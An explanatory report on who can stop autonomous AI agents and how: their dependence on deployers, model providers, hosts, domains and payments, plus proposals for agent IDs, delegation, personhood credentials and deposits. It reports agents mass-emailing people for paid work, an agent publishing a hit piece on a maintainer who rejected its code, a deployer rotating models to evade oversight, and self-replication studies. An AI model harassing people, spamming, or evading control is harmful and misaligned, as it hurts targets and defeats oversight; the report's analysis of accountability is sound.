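An agent that every relay rejects still has its email account, its model, the machine it runs on and a way to pay for them, because other suppliers provide these. If one supplier cuts it off, the agent may stop working on every network at once. But suppliers usually know much less than a moderator about what the agent has been posting.

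### What does a running agent depend on?

| What the agent needs | Who can cut it off | What they have to know | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployer | The deployer, or a court or employer with power over them | Who the deployer is | Hard, since someone else has to take over the bills and passwords |
| A model | The company that runs the model | Which customer the agent belongs to | Easy, though another model may behave differently |
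| A host machine | The hosting company, or police who can reach the machine | The machine's internet address or location | Easy with a recent copy of the agent's files |
| A domain name (for a website or email) | The company that sold the name, the registry above it, or a court | Only the name, which is public | Cheap, but old links and email addresses stop working |
| Payments | A bank, card company or currency exchange | Which account pays the bills | Slow at a bank, quick with a cryptocurrency wallet |
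| Keys and passwords | The service that issued them, but nobody for a Nostr key pair | The account name or public key | Free on Nostr, but followers stay with the old key |

The deployer has the most control. They can stop the program, delete its memory and cancel the payments within minutes. But they may not want to, or they may have forgotten that the agent exists, in which case it can keep running as long as someone's card covers the bills.

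The company that runs the model can refuse an agent's requests, whatever accounts the agent has elsewhere. But it may struggle to tell which customer to refuse, because a Mastodon moderator has only an account name and some posts, and the company's records list customer numbers and billing details. Andy, the agent that mastodon.social suspended, runs on Anthropic's Claude, so the moderators could have complained to Anthropic. Anthropic would then have had to match Andy's posts to a customer, perhaps by their wording and timing.

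A hosting company can switch off a rented machine without understanding the program on it. Administrators can often see the internet address an account on their server connects from, and look up which company the address belongs to. In October 2024, after volunteers complained, hosting companies dealt with several of the last servers sending spam.

Some hosts promise customers they will ignore complaints. *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (US Department of Justice, 2026) announced the seizure of virtualine.net, the web address of one such host. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that the host had advertised hosting for phishing, card fraud and spam, and that authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia had complained to it about one customer. The case wasn't about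 AI agents, but an agent could rent from such a host as easily as a spammer could. Seizing the host's web address doesn't in itself switch off its customers' machines.

An agent may not need its own domain name, but its email address and the server that holds its account each depend on one. In November 2026, an American seller of domain names suspended the domain of Codeberg, a German nonprofit that hosts software projects, according to a post by Gagliardoni (2026). The post gives no reason for the suspension, and Codeberg was still waiting for a final decision. Gagliardoni planned to move to national domains such as Switzerland's .ch, which American companies have less control over.

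Cutting off an agent's money takes longer to work, because the agent can run until the next bill is due. A bank can close an account, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in a wallet the deployer controls. An exchange can still refuse to turn the bitcoin into dollars, and a supplier can refuse to accept it.

A key is the only thing an agent depends on that may have no supplier. Rheingold (2026) quotes the welcome page of a forum for AI agents that has no logins or accounts, where "the key is the citizen". As on Clawstr, nobody can revoke such a key. But whoever runs the forum could still close it, and the agent can't use its key without a machine and a model.

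For anyone trying to stop an agent, these dependencies have one advantage over relays. To keep a post off Nostr, every relay has to refuse it, but to halt an agent, one essential supplier may be enough. Suppose that an agent needs a model, a machine, a domain name and a way to pay, and that each supplier independently has a 10% chance of cutting it off in a given month:

chance that the agent gets through the month = 0.9^4, or about 66%

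Now suppose the deployer has one substitute ready for each supplier, and the substitutes are just as likely to refuse. The agent loses a service only if both suppliers refuse, which has a 1% chance, so it gets through the month with probability 0.99^4, or about 96%. If every supplier were twice as likely to refuse, the figure would still be about 85%. Cutting off one supplier is therefore a good way to stop an agent only if its deployer has no substitute ready.

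### Renting an agent and owning one

If Ana's deployer rents the agent from a company, that company may supply nearly everything, including calling the model, storing Ana's memory, sending its email and keeping its account balance. Anyone harmed by Ana then has one company to complain to. That company knows which customer Ana belongs to and can switch Ana off without asking the deployer.

Now suppose the deployer runs an open-weight model on a computer at home and pays for things from a cryptocurrency wallet. The organization that published the model can't take back a copy already on the deployer's disk, and there is no hosting company or bank to complain to. Only the deployer, or someone who can find the deployer, can still stop the agent. The deployer can turn off the computer, police can take it if they know which house it is in, and the household's internet provider can disconnect the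 line.

So even this agent can be stopped, but every way to stop it now depends on one person. If that person is anonymous, a moderator can do little beyond removing accounts.

Many agents probably fall in between. A deployer might run the program at home but call a company's model, because the best open-weight models are still some months behind. The company can then stop the agent, at least until the deployer switches to another model. As open-weight models become good enough for more of agents' work, fewer deployers will need a model company.

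### What happened with iLands?

iLands runs a network of AI agents that people create through its app. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, explained on X how the agents pay for themselves. Each has a balance of tokens, an internal currency in which 1,000 tokens cover roughly $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average. An agent whose balance reaches zero goes into "Deep Rest", a pause from which it can recover.

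At the average rate, the starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days. After that, an agent has to earn money or rely on somebody to pay for it. By early September 2026, iLands had more than 27,000 agents, and many were looking for work by email.

An agent called Leo Ashford emailed Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, to correct a myth on his website and offer its services as a researcher. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes over a dozen such emails in three days, typically asking for about $25. Smith was especially annoyed because the agents were offering to do his own job. He asked Tang for comment and got no answer.

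*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026) lists other offers. One agent offered to fact-check an article for $20. Another said it was watching surveillance cameras exposed on the internet and offered to describe what happened for a fee. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money in some way.

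Tang apologized to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. The company was reviewing itself, but the finding may well be accurate, because the agents didn't need an order. They had a balance that was running down, a way to send email and a model capable of looking for clients as freelancers do. iLands also had a program called First Paycheck, and on its home page it celebrates an agent called Pip for writing to the philosopher Henry Shevlin and getting a paid commission. A company that sets up agents this way has a good deal of responsibility for the result, even if nobody there told any agent to write to Sebo.

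Tang said iLands had added a way to unsubscribe and was still reviewing three other measures:

- "Cross-agent deduplication", which presumably means checking whether another agent has already written to the same person.
- Rate limits on how much the agents can send.
- Controls that make agents stop contacting someone.

Koebler and Maiberg confirmed that recipients could now unsubscribe from all iLands emails with one link. US law already requires an opt-out in commercial email. The link puts the work on recipients, who have to get at least one unwanted email before they can use it.

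Checking across agents would probably help more than limiting each agent. If each of Sebo's 40 emails came from a different agent, only about one agent in 675 wrote to him, and a strict limit of one email per agent per week would have allowed all 40. Someone has to look at all the agents together to see the problem, and iLands can do that because it runs them. If the same agents belonged to thousands of separate deployers, each deployer would see one polite email.

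All of Smith's emails came from the domain iLands.app, so recipients' mail providers could also block every agent on the network with one rule, much as one Mastodon server can defederate from another. This would also block any emails that people wanted, such as Pip's to Shevlin.

iLands could restrain nearly all the agents on its network, even though they looked independent, with names, professions and opinions of their own. On October 23, 2026, the company counted 77,508 active agents, 77,356 of them created on iLands. Deployers had brought the other 152 from elsewhere. iLands can shut them out of its network, but some of their programs may run on machines it doesn't control.

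People who want the agents to keep running also recognize that a company, rather than the agents themselves, controls whether they do. *Petition for Meaningful Changes to iLands*, written in the name of "users and agents", asks the company to change the systems that make it hard for agents to stay active without spending money.

### Did iLands agents also join social networks?

According to iLands' own figures, 5,210 agents had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X through a connected account by October 23. The count lists no other outside network, but it may be incomplete. It covers only accounts connected through iLands, and the company's home page also mentions a TikTok account for one group of agents.

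The evidence for Mastodon is much weaker. The moderator of wandering.shop found Smith's iLands article, which is about email, not sign-ups. jaz heard from AI agents directly, but doesn't name iLands in either post about them.

Arkady resembles an iLands agent in that it signed its email to jaz with a full name, Arkady Karaitiana, and may have been unable to afford the fees. But many agents have names and no money. iLands could easily check whether Arkady was one of its agents, while jaz can only guess.

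### What can a state do by seizing a domain?

On November 18, 2026, the FBI took control of the domain of a large Mastodon server. According to *FBI stängde stor Mastodonsajt* (Anders_S, 2026), the server was Baraag.net and was known for inappropriate and illegal material.

A domain seizure changes the record that directs browsers and other servers to a site. To reach the site, they first look up which nameservers hold its numerical address. A registry keeps the master list of nameservers for all domains with a given ending, such as .net. IFTAS reports that the registration record for this domain changed to point to federal seizure nameservers, and that locks appeared on the record. The locks keep the owner from changing it back.

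The FBI did this through the .net registry, which an American company runs, and needed no help from anyone on the fediverse. If the domain had used another country's national ending, the FBI would have needed that country's cooperation.

Losing a domain is especially serious for a Mastodon server because the domain is part of every account's name. Other servers can no longer deliver posts to those accounts, and users can't transfer their followers to a new server in the normal way because the old server has to announce the move. An account on the AT Protocol or Nostr can more easily survive the loss of one host.

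Most of the fediverse had blocked Baraag.net long before the FBI acted. IFTAS says 92.6% of the services it monitors were blocking the domain, and Anders_S writes that the seizure had no effect on the rest of the network. The share may be lower among small servers that IFTAS doesn't monitor, but 92.6% is still far higher than the roughly 5% that had blocked the unmanaged servers in the pro-Russian campaign. Administrators had years to hear about Baraag.net and hardly any reason to keep it connected.

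The server had kept running for its own users despite the blocks, but the seizure made the site unreachable at its usual address for everyone. Neither would necessarily erase the server's data. IFTAS mentions reports that the FBI had also seized the server, but the registration records show only that the domain was seized. If the owners still have the machine, they could connect it to a new domain, though they would have to rebuild its links to other servers.

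The seizure also left the Mastodon software and thousands of other servers untouched. An AI agent with an account on Baraag.net would have lost that account, but its program would have kept running unless the FBI had also taken the machine it ran on.

### When a state cuts off several suppliers

The United States went much further against Autistici/Inventati, a left-wing Italian group that provided free web hosting and email. In late August 2026, the US government designated it a terrorist entity, saying it had helped the antifascist movement Antifa. The group lost its bank account and domain name, according to *Amsterdam police seize server belonging to leftist internet service provider A/I* (de Koning, 2026). Just over a week after the announcement, its volunteers decided to shut it down, partly to protect donors and users.

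In October, Amsterdam police seized one of the group's last servers at the request of the United States, to copy its disk and send the copy to US authorities. A former volunteer told de Koning that the data was encrypted and that the group had already wiped its other servers. The case raises questions about how vulnerable European internet infrastructure is to American legal measures, according to CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request*.

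Autistici/Inventati depended on much the same things as an AI agent does, though it was not an AI company. A determined government could reach its money, its domain and a machine in another country within about two months because it knew who it was dealing with. The volunteers also had reason to fear for themselves and their users, while someone who deploys an agent anonymously might not.

The case is also a strong argument against relying on governments to stop agents by cutting off their suppliers. The group had served around 20,000 organizations over 25 years, and those still using it had to find another provider. Hosting companies that fear similar treatment may drop customers after one complaint, fair or not. For most nuisance agents, a polite request to a known deployer would do less damage and probably work faster.

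### Can agents pay their own way?

To keep running without help, an agent would need to earn money, buy what it needs and set itself up again when something fails. Researchers have tested some of these abilities.

In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI tested whether models could obtain resources, copy model weights, set up copies on new machines and keep them running. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It could rent computing from cloud companies, but the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues told 32 AI systems to start a working copy of themselves on the same computer, and 11 succeeded. Some used models small enough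 to run on a personal computer.

These models are now well behind the best, so their failures in early 2025 are weak evidence about what current agents can do. The agents that succeeded also had help, because the researchers gave them the task and the tools. A copy on the same machine also still has the same owner, power supply and internet connection.

Outside the laboratory, iLands offers some of the best evidence that agents can earn money:

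| Agent | What it sold | Reported income |
|---|---|---|
| Kristie Hart | Help with a business's local visibility online | $105 |
| Miya | Rights to a series of two songs | $100 |
| Arden | A history of the Hoosac Tunnel | $25 |
| Colin Grigson | A bassline for somebody's song | $25 |
| Aria Darklight | A Dungeons & Dragons adventure | $20 |

An agent uses an average of 230 tokens a day, or about 23 cents' worth of computing, so Arden's $25 would pay for 109 days. An agent that finds a few customers a year could cover its costs.

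But the company picked these examples, and they are a handful out of more than 77,000 agents. One agent emailed journalists a story tip that "almost nobody's buying". To cover their costs at the average rate, all the agents on iLands would together have to earn about $535,000 a month. Tang said that the company was paying much of the cost, and that only 173 of the 27,000 agents were in Deep Rest. The subsidy and the starting balances may explain that low number better than the agents' earnings do. Some buyers may also have paid out of curiosity about AI agents, which won't last if everyone gets emails from 40 of them.

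An agent on iLands that earns enough to pay its bill still depends on the company for everything else, and the company can switch it off. None of these cases involves an agent that both supports itself and runs where no company or deployer can reach it. The Boom Protocol wave doesn't provide an example either, because a person could have made the changes in method.

### How many agents have nobody who can stop them?

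Nobody has counted the agents that no person or company has the power to stop, but there are probably very few. Such an agent would have to run on a machine its deployer can't reach, with no model or hosting company able to cut it off, and have some way to keep paying its running costs. On iLands, at most the 152 agents from outside (0.2% of the total) could qualify, and most of those presumably have a deployer who can turn them off. The share elsewhere could be higher, because people who run agents on their own hardware may be less likely to join iLands.

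More agents have someone who could stop them but won't. iLands describes an agent called Kael as a founder of Sanctuary, a mutual-aid network for "abandoned Agents". That term suggests that some people create an agent and then lose interest. The company behind iLands can still pause an abandoned agent there, but one running on a home computer or a cheap rented machine could continue until something breaks, and no one may be reading complaints about it.

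A moderator's most common problem is probably an agent that somebody could easily stop, when the moderator doesn't know who that person is. The figures from the Moltbook breach work out to almost 90 agents per human account. Asking one account holder to stop could have switched off a large group of agents, but outsiders couldn't tell which agents belonged to whom. When Arkady asked jaz to delete its account, jaz could do so, but didn't know who could have stopped Arkady from signing up somewhere else.

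## Could identity and accountability rules turn moderation into oversight?

In February 2026, an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh on its blog, and he had no way to find out who was running it. Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting tool for the Python programming language. The agent had submitted a small improvement through GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Willison (2026) thought the submission was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code. He had also set the task aside for beginners to learn from.

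The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then researched Shambaugh, wrote a 1,100-word blog post accusing him of prejudice and linked to it under the rejected submission. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog.

### Six days without a deployer

The agent published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, and later continued submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh asked its owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. Six days after the attack, someone came forward without giving a name.

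The deployer called the agent a social experiment to see if it could contribute to scientific software. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. They barely supervised it. When the agent mentioned a comment it had received, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the deployer directed it and a 5% chance that there was no agent.

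If Shambaugh had known from the start who deployed the agent, he could have asked them to stop it and take down the post, which stayed up even after the agent apologized. He could also have considered suing. In California, defendants can no longer escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, according to JD Supra's *When AI Agents Misbehave*. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, wants the law to treat agents as acting for whoever deploys them.

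The German research institute HIIG suggests that accountability may fit better with system design when no person decided what the agent would say. That could mean looking at OpenClaw, the software behind this agent, whose default settings invite an agent to rewrite the file that defines its personality. Better defaults might prevent some attacks, but Shambaugh would still have had no one to contact that week.

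After the deployer came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. He still didn't know the deployer's identity. Being able to contact a deployer may therefore be enough to get an agent stopped, although suing them would require knowing their name.

GitHub could have closed the agent's account, but that wouldn't have stopped the program. Matias (2026), who was collecting examples of agents used for harassment in November, expects both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

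### Identifiers that lead to a deployer

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an ID, like an aircraft's tail number. The ID could link to information such as past incidents and any other agents the copy has created. The company that runs the agent for a customer would sign the ID so that others could detect a forgery.

Suppose Ana, an AI agent, malfunctions and starts spamming several forums. Each forum blocks it and reports its ID to the company. After receiving several complaints about the same ID, the company investigates and can shut Ana down and tell its deployer. This would help with detection and attribution, and moderators could get an agent stopped by reporting an ID that the company can match to a customer.

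The deployer's name doesn't have to be public. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a newer version, which participants designed at a workshop in August 2026. A deployer registers an agent with a third-party registry and receives a pseudonym that works like a license plate for the agent. Anyone dealing with the agent can ignore the pseudonym, check that it exists or ask the registry for more information, such as the agent's permissions. If the agent caused harm, the registry would disclose sensitive details through a legal process. The plan needs no new law, because companies could start with existing standards.

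These pseudonyms are "pairwise", which normally means that an agent has a different one for each service. That protects the deployer's privacy, but the moderators of two Mastodon servers couldn't tell by comparing pseudonyms that they were dealing with the same agent. Whoever runs the registry would have to notice that complaints about several pseudonyms concerned one deployer.

IDs are much harder to require for an agent that runs on its deployer's own computer, because no company is there to attach one. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. But those certificates confirm who controls a web address, not who will answer for an agent. MJ Rathbun's deployer could also have collected a separate ID from each model company. Someone using a stolen ID could get an innocent deployer blamed.

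Few agents carry usable identification so far. Arkose Labs, which sells bot defenses, found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate had no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). That figure comes from business websites, but a Mastodon server that required verified identification today would probably turn away most well-behaved agents too. Agent platforms increasingly issue IDs, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that each uses its own format.

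### Signed permission from a person to an agent

With signed delegation, a deployer also states what the agent may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on the standards that already let someone give a calendar app access to their appointments. A service could check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has allowed the action.

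Ana's deployer might sign a statement allowing Ana to post from one account, up to 20 times a day, until the end of March. A server could then refuse a 21st post on any day. If the deployer withdrew the permission, every server that checked for it would refuse Ana's posts, though Ana's program would keep running.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. Under *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, an agent can never pass on more permission than it has. But *AI Identity* (2026) found no standard ready for real use that lets every service along a chain of agents trace the work back to the person who started it. Standards groups are still working on the problem.

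Payment companies have made more progress. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists schemes from Google, from OpenAI with Stripe, and from Visa. In Google's scheme, the user signs an authorization tied to a particular transaction. Payments are an easier case than social networks because banks have usually checked who their customers are.

A signature proves only that whoever holds a key agreed to something. On Nostr, Ana's deployer could create a second key pair for free, label it as the responsible person's and sign a valid delegation that identifies nobody. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) therefore requires every delegation chain to end at a "trusted root". *AgentDID* (2026) also needs qualified issuers to check claims about an agent, although it describes its design as "trustless".

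Delegation probably wouldn't have prevented the attack on Shambaugh either. The deployer had told the agent to submit code, respond to comments and blog often, so writing an angry post about a rejected submission was within its permissions.

AT Protocol developers have discussed labels that would confirm that someone answers for an agent, without proving anyone's legal identity. Such a label would have given Shambaugh the way to reach the deployer that he lacked, as long as the deployer took part and kept reading their messages.

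### Proving that an account belongs to one person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets people prove they are human without giving their name. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential after a check that AI can't easily fake, perhaps one that requires them to appear in person. The person's device then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one.

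Each service sees a different pseudonym for the same person, and neither the services nor the issuer can link these pseudonyms. Any given service always sees the same pseudonym for that person, so it can limit each person to one account and keep out someone it has banned. This would be a big change for a Nostr relay, where a banned user can currently return with a new key pair for free.

The credential would greatly limit bulk registration. The human accounts behind Moltbook's agents had almost 90 agents each on average. If each human account belonged to a different person, a server that accepted one agent account per credential would have admitted only one agent from each person.

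On the fediverse, though, each server would probably count as a separate service. One person could then open an account on every server, and no two servers could link the accounts. Server operators could agree to treat their servers as a single service and allow each person one account across all of them. But this would also let them link the accounts of someone who keeps their professional life on one server and their sex life on another.

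The credential doesn't prove that a person writes the posts. Ana's deployer could use their own credential to register Ana. South and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a human-only community could admit agents that act for verified people. A deployer who wanted more accounts could pay other people for the use of their credentials.

Some people couldn't get a credential, or would be afraid to. Someone without papers may not qualify for one from a government, and a dissident may fear that the government can trace it. Adler and colleagues suggest several issuers, some of which could rely on social connections or biometrics instead of official documents. But *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) points out that each method adds its own institution. More issuers would also let some people collect several credentials.

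### Deposits that abusers lose

A deposit can make a deployer pay for abuse without anyone learning who they are. The deployer pays a sum on joining and gets it back on leaving, unless moderators find abuse. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, mentions such deposits as one possible way to stop a single deployer from posing as many independent agents.

Let *G* be what an abuser gains from one account, *q* the chance that moderators catch the abuse and keep the deposit, and *D* the deposit. Assuming the abuser keeps the gain even when caught, abuse doesn't pay if:

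*q* × *D* > *G*

With a gain of $5 and a 10% chance of being caught, the deposit must be more than $50. Better detection lowers this a great deal:

| Chance of losing the deposit | Deposit must exceed, for a $5 gain | Deposit must exceed, for a $100 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | $10,000 |
| 10% | $50 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $10 | $200 |

Honest newcomers also have to put up the $50 deposit. If moderators wrongly keep one honest deposit in fifty, the average loss is $1, but one person in fifty loses the full $50. Anyone who has to borrow the money bears the cost of borrowing even if the whole deposit is returned.

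A plain fee of just over $5 would deter the same abuser even if moderators never caught anyone. But honest people wouldn't get it back, and once deployers have paid it, they have nothing more to lose. A deposit gives them a reason to make sure their agent follows the rules for as long as the account exists.

Someone also has to decide when a deposit is forfeited. If the server keeps the money, it profits from finding abuse, which is an awkward incentive when most servers already run at a loss. The server could instead give the money to charity and let people from another server hear appeals.

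The calculation fits spammers better than MJ Rathbun's deployer, who had no obvious financial gain. Still, the risk of losing $50 might have persuaded the deployer to read the agent's posts. One of Shambaugh's readers suggested charging agents $100 in bitcoin to submit code, and another wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from someone.

### Warnings shared between networks

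An agent can avoid many of these penalties by moving somewhere that has no record of it. Operators of servers, labelers and relays could warn each other about individual agents, whereas the fediverse's denylists cover whole servers.

In *We need to build "trust" in this space and the fedivers*, a discussion on a forum for ActivityPub developers, one participant suggested that networks with different designs could choose to accept each other's "trust reports". Each server would decide how to use the scores. For example, if one system rated an account 0.72, a server that hides everything below 0.75 would hide that account, but another server could use the same score only to decide which accounts to check first.

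Labelers and Nostr users can already publish warnings of this kind, but Ana's Mastodon account, AT Protocol identifier and Nostr key have nothing in common that a moderator could look up. A warning about one won't help moderators recognize the others unless Ana has linked them publicly or uses the same agent ID everywhere. Pairwise pseudonyms and personhood credentials would make the accounts harder to connect, because they are designed to prevent such links.

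False warnings could spread as easily as true ones. MJ Rathbun persuaded many readers that Shambaugh was in the wrong, and a similar agent could write a detailed report about an innocent moderator and send it from ten accounts. Servers could reduce this danger by accepting warnings only from teams they know, and by requiring each warning to include evidence, an expiry date and somewhere to appeal. AT Protocol labels have no field for evidence.

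Deployers would also adapt. The same participant warned that if servers trust accounts more than a year old, those accounts will simply become more expensive on the black market.

### Who should control identity?

All five proposals depend on someone besides the moderator and the deployer:

| Proposal | Functions it could help with | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | Detect, attribute, stop | The company or registry that knows the deployer |
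| Signed delegation | Detect, attribute, limit | Whoever confirms who signed |
| Personhood credentials | Limit | The issuer |
| Deposits | Limit | Whoever holds the money and judges abuse |
| Shared warnings | Detect, limit | Whoever issues the warnings |

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, with platforms required to enforce them. He argues that journalism, hiring and law all rely on being able to trace an action to someone with a reputation to lose. An agent can discard its name and start again, so a ban on one server has little effect on its deployer. A shared authority could apply penalties to the deployer across servers. It could also protect people who never joined a network and have no moderator to ask for help.

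Others think such an authority would bring back the central control these protocols were built to avoid. In the forum discussion, one participant called the lack of any formal government between fediverse servers "a feature". Anyone who could withdraw an identity everywhere would have much the same power as a central operator, and could use it against people as well as agents.

Anonymous users would have the most to lose. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that weaker anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues add that governments could force companies to reveal who uses a particular agent. A promise to disclose names only through a legal process protects people about as well as the courts in the relevant country do. A registry of names would be an obvious target in a case like that of Autistici/Inventati, which its volunteers shut down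 partly to protect users.

Even without names, agents can reveal a lot about the people they work for. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services could link that agent's activities, they could learn far more about that person than they would from visits to airline websites.

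Supporters can answer that only agents would need an ID, so people could stay anonymous. But an agent-only rule is hard to enforce because an agent can claim to be a person, and moderators often can't tell. They then have to tolerate the evasion or ask everyone to prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues recognize that identity systems can create this kind of friction for people.

Requiring everyone who posts to identify themselves to a single authority doesn't seem worth the privacy that honest people would lose, because dishonest deployers could rent an identity or use a server that ignores the rule. The argument for compulsory identification is stronger where an agent moves large sums of money, since the possible harm is greater and banks already check their customers.

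### Letting each community set its own terms

Communities could instead require proof only for what they let in. Hadfield and colleagues want requirements to rise with the stakes, as a person needs ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments in which agents without an ID can still use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

A Mastodon server might let any account post to its followers, ask for a personhood credential before an account replies to many strangers, and require a registered deployer for an agent that sends hundreds of replies a day. Flanagan notes that an agent can prove it has someone's authority without revealing who that person is, so the server wouldn't need to collect names.

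Communities already differ in what they require. For example, toot.wales charges fees and Pyramid requires invitations. Anonymous people can look for a community that allows anonymity, and a mistaken rule on one server does limited damage.

An agent can look for the least demanding community too. Other servers would then have to apply their own rules to the replies it sends them. On the AT Protocol, a labeler could mark accounts whose deployers it can reach, and apps could hold back replies from agents without that mark. Fediverse servers would first need to agree on how to share proof that a deployer can be reached. One participant in the forum discussion already runs a personal server that connects only to servers he has approved. He has less to worry about, but he rarely discovers anyone new there, so he keeps a second account on an open server.

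The arrangement could also become more centralized than anyone intended. If Bluesky's app or mastodon.social accepted credentials from only one issuer, most people would need a credential from that issuer, whatever smaller communities decided. People would have a meaningful choice of issuer only if large services accepted several.

Admission rules also protect only the community that sets them. Shambaugh enforced Matplotlib's rule about contributions from agents, but the agent published its attack on its own blog, where it didn't need anyone's approval.
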